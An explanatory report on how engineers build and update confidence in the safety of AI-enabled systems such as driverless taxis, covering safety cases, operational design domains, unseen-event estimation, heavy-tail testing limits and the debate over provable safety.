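# Building and updating confidence in AI-enabled systems that operate in open-ended environments

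## What is being assured, and what confidence means

In an AI-enabled system, a component learned from data performs at least one function that matters to safety. Driverless cars, autonomous ships and some clinical software are examples. Developers cannot list in advance every situation that such a system will meet, so they cannot write a complete specification or test the system against one. Somebody still has to decide whether the system may operate, and the evidence from tests, simulations, design analysis and past use is always partial. Work on confidence in these systems concerns how strongly such evidence supports a claim of safety, and how that support should change when new records arrive or the developer alters the software.

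Driverless taxi services are a convenient example because several already carry passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). A driverless taxi typically has cameras, radar and laser scanners. A neural network turns their readings into a list of objects, such as pedestrians and parked vans, and their positions. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which developers tune on example data. Other software, some of it learned and some hand-written, predicts how the objects will move, chooses a path, and controls the steering and brakes.

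### The taxi's surroundings

City streets are an open world, meaning an environment that can always produce situations that the system's designers neither listed nor represented. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, separates three spaces around any task. The modelled universe is whatever the system's own categories can represent; for the taxi, that might be pedestrians, cyclists, cars and so on. The known universe is what the designers know about, and it includes things for which they provided no category, such as a mattress sliding off a truck. Beyond it lies the possible universe, which Dietterich takes to be "presumably unbounded". Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper for the US Department of Defense, offer a passenger jet landing on a highway as an example: it is very unlikely, yet people expect an autonomous car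 to avoid hitting the jet. (Once somebody has written the jet down, of course, it belongs to the known universe. The trouble lies with whatever nobody has written down.)

Developers narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. According to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft United Nations regulation of January 2026 would have manufacturers describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. An ODD is different from a service area. Waymo's Los Angeles cars do not yet serve the city's main airport, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the company is still in talks with airport officials, so the airport's exclusion does not necessarily mean that the cars cannot handle it. Unexpected events can also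 happen within an ODD. For example, a mattress can fall off a truck on a dry afternoon, on a mapped street, at 25 miles per hour.

### Claims, arguments and assessors

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, usually safety. Kapusta and colleagues define it as producing "grounds for sufficient confidence" that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They also require that the system be operating within its defined scope and that the grounds hold throughout its life.

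Those grounds are usually set out in a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions on which the argument depends. The taxi's safety case might claim that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector identifies any pedestrian on or near the crossing and locates them correctly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a claim of this sort as an example. The evidence would include detection results on thousands of recorded crossings and measurements of braking on a test track. The argument would be roughly that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour and braking at half the acceleration of gravity stops in about 18 metres, and half a second of delay before the brakes act adds about 7 more, so detection at 50 metres leaves ample room.

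This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. On packed snow, braking might fall to a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The same stop then takes about 46 metres plus the 7, and the car reaches the crossing even though the detector met its requirement exactly. Snow is a defeater for this argument, meaning a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The developer can answer it by excluding snow from the ODD or by making the car drive more slowly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists the search for defeaters among the qualitative ways of judging how far to trust an argument, alongside quantitative methods that put a number on that trust.

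The assessor is the person or body that makes this judgment. In the European Union, authorities must test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own compliance, as Sidley explains. So in the United States, the first people to judge a robotaxi's safety case may work for the company that wrote it, unless the company hires an outside assessor.

### Failure rate, confidence and network score

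People use the word "confidence" loosely in this field, and three different quantities get mixed up as a result.

One is the system's true failure rate, λ, which here is the number of injury crashes per mile that the taxis would average in the long run over the mix of situations they actually meet (their operational profile). A company can't observe λ directly and can only count crashes. Waymo's published figures, as relayed in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), give 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, or about 182 crashes. If the same fleet could drive the same miles again, chance alone would move the count by 13 or so in either direction, so 0.67 is only an estimate of the true rate. It is also an average, and the rate on a wet night may be several times the rate on a dry morning.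 For this reason, some work drops the single global rate, including *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components situation by situation. Raw counts are even more misleading. Crashes involving Waymo taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, although by the company's account crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

The assessor's confidence is the degree of justified belief that the failure rate λ is below some limit λ₀, given the evidence E, written P(λ < λ₀ | E). It can grow as evidence accumulates even if the failure rate stays the same. Someone has to choose the limit. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, and Sidley notes that the draft global text attaches no number to its requirements. Suppose an assessor chooses a limit of one injury crash per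 million miles. A newly launched taxi with a true rate of 0.67 per million would meet it, and would have about a 99% chance of completing its first 10,000 miles without an injury crash. But a taxi ten times as dangerous would have about a 94% chance of doing the same, so a record of no crashes would barely help the assessor tell the two apart. Over 271 million miles, the more dangerous taxi would have some 1,800 injury crashes, and the difference would be plain.

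Such a probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If the company's records omitted some crashes, or if most of the miles came from easy streets, the calculation could give a false claim a high probability. Engineers use the term "assurance uncertainty" for this further doubt about whether the argument is complete and valid.

Confidence can also mean the score that a neural network attaches to a single output. The taxi's detector might label a shape "pedestrian, 0.98". In a common design, the network computes a raw number zᵢ for each category i, and a final step called softmax divides exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all categories, which gives positive scores that add up to one. Developers call the scores calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct, so that about 98% of the labels scored 0.98 are right. Training does not guarantee this, and a network that is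 calibrated on the test images may be poorly calibrated in another city. Because the scores must add up to one over the listed categories, an object that fits none of them can still receive a high score for one.

A detector's score of 0.98 can't be converted into a 2% chance of an accident. The detector processes images of the same pedestrian many times a second, so one wrong label may do no harm. Missing a pedestrian altogether is dangerous, but it produces no box and no score. A fleet could therefore produce consistently high scores and still have an unacceptable failure rate, and an assessor who had seen only the scores would have little ground for confidence either way.

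### How engineers assure conventional software

Safety engineers had methods for assuring software long before cars used neural networks. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), their standards define functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, which engineers usually take to mean random hardware faults or systematic design errors. Engineers identify hazards, derive requirements that would prevent them, break those requirements down until programmers can write code to meet them, and then verify the code against the requirements by testing, review and sometimes mathematical proof. They record each step so that an assessor can trace a line of code back to the hazard it is meant to prevent.

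*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, identifies five principles common to the standards for aircraft, railway, automotive and general industrial software. It calls them "4+1" because one principle applies across the other four.

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to system hazards. Some infusion pumps, for instance, registered a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could set the pump to 100. A requirement that the software be "correct" would not have directed anyone to that failure. With a learned component, engineers can still name the hazard, such as driving into a pedestrian, but they cannot define "pedestrian" in pixels, so the training examples have to supply that part of the requirement.

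Engineers must then preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail (principle 2). In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had wanted to prevent the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air, so they had translated "on the ground" into measurable conditions: more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, on one gear, and that wheel slid on the water without reaching the required speed. The software withheld the spoilers and thrust reversers, as specified, and two people died. A learned component widens the gap between intent and detail, because engineers must translate a human concept into a statistic they can measure on images. In the AMLAS example, identifying pedestrians becomes a rule that no box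 drawn by the detector may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A detector that draws no box satisfies this rule, so engineers need a separate requirement for missed pedestrians.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a software error shut down the descent engines too early, and the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. In a learned component, no passage of code corresponds to the requirement, so verification relies largely on samples. A good result on a sample supports a claim about how often the component meets the requirement, but it does not prove that the component always will.

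Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid, so principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour itself. The software on a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 had correctly ignored a faulty accelerometer for years. A restart cleared its record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the first one. In a learned component, such behaviour can arise from training, without any design decision that an engineer could review.

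The "plus one" is that confidence in all of this should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. On the Boeing 777, nothing else would prevent a loss of control if the primary flight computer failed, so the computer's makers built in triple redundancy and produced mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised one, so less evidence was needed for the computerised one. This approach is hard to apply to a learned component because the standards raise confidence by prescribing more rigorous techniques as risk increases, and several of those techniques, such as line-by-line code review, have no useful equivalent for a network's weights.

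The principles still apply to the taxi. Its developer needs to set the right requirements, keep the detailed requirements faithful to them, show that the system satisfies them, look for unexpected behaviour, and establish confidence in proportion to the risk. But the evidence engineers can produce for each principle is weaker, especially the evidence that the system satisfies its requirements. Even for conventional software, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly acknowledge that how to manage confidence is still being investigated and debated.

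### Improving the system and improving the belief

Developers of AI-enabled systems often promise continuous improvement, a phrase that covers two loops using much the same data. The first loop changes the system. The taxi company collects driving records, picks out the cases that its cars handled badly, retrains or rewrites the software, tests it and releases it. In the second loop, the company and its assessors update their justified belief about the system. They compare the records with the claims and assumptions in the safety case, raise or lower their confidence, and amend the argument where it has turned out wrong. A record of a car that braked late for a person in a carnival costume is used in both loops, as a training example and as evidence against the claim that the detector finds pedestrians.

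A system's safety and an assessor's confidence in it can change independently. Confidence in an unchanged self-driving taxi may rise as it completes more miles without incident, or drop suddenly when someone finds a flaw in the test data. A new release may be safer than the old one even though the assessor initially has less reason to believe it is safe. The taxi can also become less safe without any change to its software, because sensors degrade and the city around it changes.

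Beliefs about a system tend to lag behind the system because a developer can change software much faster than rare events can reveal the effect of the change. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español. Suppose it replaced its driving software every month. Each version would cover about 17 million miles, and at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles the company would expect about 11 crashes per version. If one release halved the true rate, the expected count would fall to between 5 and 6. An actual count of 8 that month would not reliably show whether even this large improvement had happened, because a count of 8 or fewer occurs about one month in five under the old rate, and a count of 8 or more occurs about as often under the new one. By the time the effect was clear, several later versions would have replaced that release. The delay is much longer for deaths, which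 are far rarer than injuries. After each release, somebody also has to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies, revise the safety case and submit it to the assessor again.

This is why *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from the Norwegian classification and assurance company DNV, treats assurance as a continuous process that a one-time assessment cannot replace. Kapusta and colleagues likewise divide the work into preparing for, establishing and maintaining assurance, and hold that any declaration of assurance must depend on its maintenance. On that view, if a taxi company stopped monitoring its fleet, its safety case would weaken from that day on, even if every car kept driving exactly as before.

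## Why an open world cannot be fully specified or tested

No taxi company can list every situation its cars will encounter. Engineers can still estimate how often the cars will encounter a situation missing from the list, and sometimes whether more driving will help.

### What the system can represent

Designers already know about some of what is missing. A network trained to tell a fixed set of categories apart learns the features that separate those categories, and nothing in the training rewards it for learning others. Dietterich gives an example from ecology, where biologists judge the health of a stream by counting the insects in it. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and computer scientists trained a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. But there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide, and a net dragged through a stream also brings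 up leaves and rubbish. The classifier could only choose among its 54 groups, so it would assign a leaf to one of them. In 2011 a simple estimate of how well it could reject unfamiliar specimens gave an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that at the setting where both error rates were equal, it would accept a fifth of the unfamiliar specimens and reject a fifth of the familiar ones. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until somebody solved that problem.

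The entomologists knew about leaves, so leaves belonged to their known universe and were missing only from the classifier's modelled universe. Foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of images and text, narrow this gap between the known and the modelled. Dietterich considers their modelled universe nearly identical to the known universe, although he warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. A foundation model that has never processed a picture of a Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel, might still have the features needed to tell one apart from a bicycle or a skateboard. Foundation models help less with things that nobody has yet photographed or described.

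Designing against known hazards also makes a system what Dietterich calls "robust yet fragile". Engineers put a safety margin around each known hazard, then optimise cost, weight or speed within the remaining design space. The best design tends to lie close to the edge of that space, so a small change in conditions can produce a new kind of failure. For example, a taxi tuned to pass parked cars with just enough room for an opening door leaves no extra room for a wheelchair ramp unfolding from a van.

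### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has malfunctioned. Engineers who follow it sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. For the taxi, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun floods the camera and the car brakes late |
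| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a parade float, but the car stops for one anyway | Nobody thought of a cable hanging across the road, and the car drives into it |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous cells. Analysis and exploratory testing turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and a design change or a restriction on use can then make a known scenario harmless. The risk from a cell depends on how often its scenarios occur and how much harm they do, so a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century may pose less risk than one known scenario that occurs every week. The developer can test each known hazardous scenario and show the assessor the result, but it can't do this for unknown ones. The argument about those has to be partly statistical, and demonstrating a very low failure rate statistically takes an enormous amount of driving.

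Under this standard, harm occurs when a circumstance in the environment, called a triggering condition, exposes a weakness in the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* applies this account to learned components. The weakness may be a specification insufficiency, where the requirements don't cover a situation the system encounters. If the developer requires the detector to find pedestrians on or near crossings and somebody steps out in the middle of a block, the detector can meet its requirement and the car can still hit the person. In a performance insufficiency, the requirement covers the situation but the technology can't meet it, as when lens flare hides a pedestrian or a manhole cover sends back a radar reflection that looks like an obstacle.

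A developer fixes a specification insufficiency by rewriting the requirement and testing against the new version, and fixes a performance insufficiency with better sensors, more training data or a narrower ODD. With a learned component, it may be hard to tell which one has occurred, because the training examples partly specify what the component should do. If the examples include nobody in a wheelchair and the detector misses a wheelchair user, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a requirement was omitted or the detector performed poorly.

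Even known scenarios have too many combinations to test them all. If engineers describe a scenario by ten attributes, such as rainfall and road width, and allow five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combinations. A large company could simulate all of those. With twenty attributes there are about 95 trillion, and a million computers each running one simulation a minute would need about 180 years to simulate them all.

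### From complexity to assurance uncertainty

Missing requirements and imperfect sensors also affect how far an assessor can trust the safety case. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how uncertainty accumulates between the operating environment and the safety case. The environment is so varied that developers overlook some conditions altogether. The paper calls the result "ontological" uncertainty, because developers are missing a whole category of thing and not just a measurement. Sensors then give a noisy and incomplete view of that environment. Developers use machine learning largely because hand-written rules cope badly with such inputs, but a network's output adds uncertainty of its own.

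All this produces what Rueß and Burton call a semantic gap, a difference between what people intended the system to do and what they specified. The gap also grows when a machine takes over decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgment. A human driver will cross a solid line to pass an ambulance that is loading a patient, and most people would approve, but it is very hard to write down when this is acceptable.

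As a result, developers may choose the wrong criteria for "safe enough", and an assessor has less reason to believe that the safety case describes the real system. Suppose tests give 99% confidence that the detector meets its requirement, but the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the requirement omits something important. If the two doubts are independent, confidence in the safety claim is about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. Further testing against the same requirement could never raise it above 90%. Raising it further would take a better requirement or stronger grounds for trusting the existing one. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the causes of this kind of doubt and proposes several extensions to conventional assurance, but claims only that together they may go some way towards reducing the gaps.

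### Estimating the probability of the unseen

A developer can estimate how often it will meet something new, even though it can't list what it has overlooked. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. They estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

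If a company sorts 10,000 logged events from its taxis into types and finds 150 types that occur exactly once, an estimated 150/10,000, or 1.5%, of further events will be of a type it has never logged. The reasoning is that a logged event would have been new to somebody who had only the other 9,999 if its type occurs nowhere else in the log, which is true of 150 of the 10,000 events.

Let pᵢ be the probability that an event is of type i. After n events, type i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen types, known as the missing mass, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n. Type i occurs exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after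 n − 1 events. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) also reports that its bias falls as 1/n.

Random error is more of a problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* also shows that for any method of estimating the missing mass, there is some distribution of types for which the mean squared error is at least 0.25/n. With 10,000 events, this means a typical error of at least half a percentage point in the worst case, which is large compared with an estimate of 1.5%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on another subject that uses the same estimate, quotes a bound of exp(−ε²n) on the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more. For 10,000 events and an ε of two percentage points, the bound is about 2%. Both results allow for the worst possible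 distribution, so the error in a particular log may well be smaller.

The estimate depends on assumptions that driving data often violate. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states the main one, that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, but events on a street come in clusters. A taxi that drives past a carnival might log thirty people in costume within ten minutes. Costumes are then no longer a type seen only once, so they count as familiar in the estimate after a single afternoon. The result also depends on how finely the company divides its types. If "animal in the road" is one type, new types soon stop appearing in the log, but if every species counts separately, they will keep appearing for years. A person or system also has to recognise each new type as new. If the detector labels a Onewheel rider as a pedestrian and nobody checks,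 the new type goes unrecorded.

The figure also doesn't measure severity. The missing 1.5% might all be oddly shaped litter, or it might include something that will kill a passenger. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" items, which here could mean hazardous ones. If three of the 150 types seen once were hazardous, the chance that the next event is of a new hazardous type would be about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But an estimate based on three events is very imprecise. If none of the 150 had been hazardous, the estimate would have been zero, which no assessor should accept as the true chance of meeting a new type of hazard on the street.

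A detector trained on only one picture of a Onewheel can't be relied on to recognise the next one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the calculation from types that never occurred to types that occurred too few times for reliable performance. The engineer sets the minimum number of occurrences.

### When fixing faults stops helping

The missing 1.5% must be spread over many types, because any single type that common would almost certainly have appeared in 10,000 events. The estimate does not show whether there are hundreds of types or millions. That number determines how much a company gains by driving to find faults and then fixing them.

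Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, made this point in slides for a NASA workshop by comparing two imaginary worlds. The example here is a smaller version of his. In both worlds, the taxis meet one hazardous surprise per million miles. In the ten-type world, there are ten equally rare types of surprise, so each type appears once per 10 million miles. In the 100,000-type world, there are 100,000 equally rare types, so each appears once per 100 billion miles. The company drives 10 million miles and then fixes every type it has seen, perfectly and without introducing new faults.

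If there are K types, the chance that a given type has appeared after m million miles is 1 − exp(−m/K), which is also the expected share of the hazard that the company removes. With K = 10 and m = 10, this share is about 63%, and the taxis now go about 2.7 million miles between surprises. With K = 100,000 and the same mileage, the share is about 0.01%, and the distance between surprises rises from 1,000,000 miles to 1,000,100. The company has found and fixed about ten faults in the 100,000-type world, perhaps more than in the ten-type world, but has barely reduced the hazard. To remove half of it, the company would need to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take nearly 350 years at the 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo's fleet now adds. At the same rate, removing half of the hazard in the ten-type world would take about two weeks.

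Koopman compares two hypothetical worlds, one with 100 types of surprise and one with 100,000, each tested for a billion miles. In the first, testers meet every type about ten times. In the second, they meet 1% of the types, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A company can get some idea of which world it is in by checking whether surprises repeat. In the ten-type world, ten surprises would typically include about four types seen once and several seen more than once. The Good-Turing estimate applied to the surprises alone would be near 37%, which matches the share of the hazard that remains. In the 100,000-type world, all ten surprises would almost certainly be of different types, and the estimate would be 100%. This method works only if the company leaves the software unchanged while it collects the surprises. If it fixes each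 fault immediately, no type can recur, and it must instead check whether the distance between surprises is growing.

Real faults are not equally rare, and a fix may cover more than the case that prompted it. Retraining a detector on one carnival costume could help with many others. If each repair in the 100,000-type world removed a family of 1,000 related types, there would be only 100 families, and 10 million miles would remove about 10% of the hazard instead of 0.01%. The value of each repair therefore depends heavily on how well learned components generalise from the failures that developers show them, which is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the name for a world in which very many rare types together make up a large share of what happens. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends generalising from road data to whole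 classes of unusual situations, but warns that a heavy tail could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman discusses remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps the car. He calls it the "unlikely hero" but thinks the industry needs to get serious about how effective it is. Remote assistance doesn't require anyone to have listed the situation in advance, but somebody or something must still notice that the car needs help.

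### Change after the tests

All these calculations assume that the world stays as it was when the company collected its data, but streets change. Dietterich mentions the Onewheel as a new object for automated cars, and COVID in chest X-rays, for which no classifier trained before 2020 could have had a category. A type that did not exist last year could not have appeared in last year's log, so the Good-Turing estimate from that log does not account for it.

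The mix of familiar situations can also shift. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, notes that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If a system's use concentrates on situations that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 5% on wet nights. On a test set with 98% of the pedestrians in dry daylight and 2% on wet nights, it misses about 0.2% overall. If the detector is later used for a night service through a rainy winter, and half of the pedestrians appear on wet nights, it misses about 2.6%.

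Other road users also adapt, partly in response to the taxis themselves. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people may exploit the fixed rules by which such cars drive, for instance to force one to the side of the road. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always stops might step out in front of it sooner, making close encounters more frequent. Rueß and Burton add that cars from different manufacturers, each with its own norms of behaviour, may interact in ways that no single manufacturer controls. A company can't fully test for these effects beforehand, because a pilot fleet of twenty cars will not change road users' habits the way two thousand might.

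### What narrowing the ODD achieves

A developer that can't cover every situation can restrict where and how the system operates. For a self-driving car, excluding snow removes a known hazard, and keeping to a few mapped neighbourhoods reduces the variety of situations, so each mile of testing is better evidence about later miles. Some restrictions even reduce the danger from things nobody has thought of. A low speed limit gives the car a better chance of stopping for any obstacle it detects, even one it can't identify, and makes a collision less severe if it doesn't stop in time. Braking at half the acceleration of gravity, a car stops in about 13 metres from 25 miles per hour and about 51 metres from 50.

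No plausible operational design domain (ODD) would exclude a mattress falling off a truck, and stating an ODD does not show that the evidence covers that domain. Dietterich observes that machine learning practitioners usually gather data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for other purposes, which does not guarantee good coverage of the operational domain.

The car can also leave its ODD without anybody noticing. Rain increases gradually, so a limit such as "no heavy rain" has no clear boundary, and the car has to judge the rain from sensors that the rain is degrading. A patch of ice may be a few metres long and look like wet asphalt. The vehicle itself can also change. Dietterich's examples are a flat tyre and a loss of power steering, either of which could invalidate the braking and steering figures in the safety case while the weather and the road remain within their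 limits. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) concludes that a deployed vehicle has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold. The vehicle may be unable to check some of them by direct measurement, such as those about the friction of the road 40 metres ahead.

Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs can catch some of these departures. Dietterich reports that deep learning and foundation models have greatly improved these monitors, but that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

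### The dispute over proof

Some researchers think that engineers should prove safety within an explicit model of the world rather than rely on enumeration. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and others, 2024) describes this approach, which has three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model.

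Rueß and Burton give a simple example of such a guarantee. Let S be a set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings, and let EB be the emergency braking system. Engineers would have to verify that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in S always leads to a state in S.

A world model of this kind does not have to list everything that might happen. Dalrymple and his co-authors want it to over-approximate conservatively where feasible, allowing for more possibilities than will really occur. For example, it can assume that any pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier then checks that the car is safe whatever the pedestrian does. If the proof succeeds, it covers every costume and every motive for running, including those nobody thought of. Similarly, a rule about "any solid object on the road" covers the mattress and even the passenger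 jet. This is a serious answer to the heavy-tail argument, since one proof can deal with 100,000 types at once.

A car that allows for everything that might happen can hardly move. Suppose the taxi is about to pass a pedestrian standing 2 metres from its path. Moving at 3 metres per second, the pedestrian could be in the way in 0.67 seconds. If the brakes take half a second to act, only 0.17 seconds of braking remain, so the taxi is certain to stop in time only if it was travelling at less than about 2 miles per hour.

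*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* avoids this by proving something narrower. It relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules, and assumes that other road users behave lawfully and fairly reasonably. Simple, verified code would check each action the neural network proposes and block any that breaks the rules, while conventional reliability engineering would supply the sensors' failure rates. The resulting claim is that the car will not cause accidents, which is weaker than claiming that it will not have any. The post defends this as the standard for human drivers, whom nobody expects to avoid a person leaping out from behind a van. That standard is fair for assigning blame, but a limit on injury crashes per mile usually applies regardless of fault, so an assessor who has set such a limit would need further evidence.

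In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one reader objected that the proofs hold only in an extremely simplified world, and that applying them to real roads is the whole problem. For example, a slippery road could make the car's estimate of its braking distance wrong even if every sensor works. The author replied that traditional safety analysis already deals with slippery roads. Another reader expected that the checking code would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. The author agreed that this was the hardest part but did not think it was impossible, because many of the rules amount to limiting the car's speed.

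Dietterich raises a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. He accepts that engineers can handle aleatoric uncertainty, the ordinary variation among inputs like those in the training data. His concern is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the system's own lack of knowledge. To act cautiously around an unfamiliar object, the car needs an internal representation that separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and he believes that nobody can guarantee such a representation. Since a proof of safety in an open world would need a perfect measure of the system's own ignorance, he concludes that no such proof is possible. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The post's author agreed with the general point, denied that it affected his narrower claim, and renamed the post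 accordingly.

Burton, Zou and their colleagues make a more modest case for explicit models. Zou argues that a model can predict well and still be inadequate for assurance, because it may have learned which things occur together without representing what causes what. Suppose the taxis can detect obstacles at 80 metres in clear weather, when they drive at 40 miles per hour and need about 42 metres to stop. In fog they can detect obstacles at only 30 metres, but they slow to 30 miles per hour and need about 25 metres to stop. The logs show no collisions in either condition, so a model trained only to find correlations may treat fog as harmless. A causal model would contain separate equations for how fog affects detection distance and how speed affects stopping distance. An engineer could use it to work out that if a software update kept the taxis at 40 miles per hour in fog, they would need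 about 42 metres to stop but detect obstacles at only 30 metres.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models that combine such causal relations with probabilities and explicit constraints, in a form that a machine can verify. The models are meant to reduce the semantic gap in safety requirements and to support hazard analysis and monitoring in operation. The paper's examples from automated driving show how an engineer would use the method, but they don't measure how many hazards it would find that other methods miss. Dietterich's objection also applies, because people build the model from what they know. If nobody has included the effect of low sun on the camera, the model will produce a high-confidence answer that ignores it.

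Recent work largely accepts that the guarantees are conditional. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose explicit world models as a boundary between neural networks and formal reasoning, but warn against treating these models as unquestionable. They write that in an open world the link between what sensors measure and the model's concepts is often incomplete, so the component that feeds the model should be able to report "unknown". *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that safety conclusions should remain conditional on assumptions, such as those about dynamics and operating conditions, and that the system should defer or abstain when current evidence does not support them. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), adds that predictive accuracy alone can't establish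 that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can each lead to unsafe decisions.

Dietterich is right that no model can prove safety without assumptions, and the better-argued proposals for explicit models no longer claim otherwise. Unlike a large test set, explicit models give an assessor a list of assumptions that people can dispute and a fleet can check. One example is the assumption that pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second. Taxis can record everyone who exceeds that speed, and the developer can raise the limit or slow the cars down. But a person on a Onewheel can travel more than twice as fast. If the detector labels the rider "pedestrian", the proof will apply the wrong limit, and whether the car recognises this in time depends on the learned component that the proof was supposed to make safe.

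## How much operation a safety claim requires

A developer can also drive the car on real streets and count its failures. This requires no list of situations or model of how pedestrians move, and the count includes crashes caused by hazards that nobody anticipated. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a record without one is weak evidence of safety unless it covers a great deal of driving.

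### The failure-free distance

Suppose that deaths involving a taxi occur at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on any other. The number of deaths over d miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λd, and the chance of no deaths at all is exp(−λd). The assessor wants to reject any car whose rate exceeds the limit λ₀. Among those cars, one barely over the limit has the best chance of passing, and that chance is exp(−λ₀d). If the assessor accepts a probability α of passing such a car by luck, the required distance is

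d = −ln(α) / λ₀

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, includes this formula as a rule for when a developer has done enough test driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. A car behind may then hit the vehicle, so the example bases its limit on the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. The standard requires no particular level of confidence, and its example uses 67%. At 99%, the test distance would be about 4.2 times as long.

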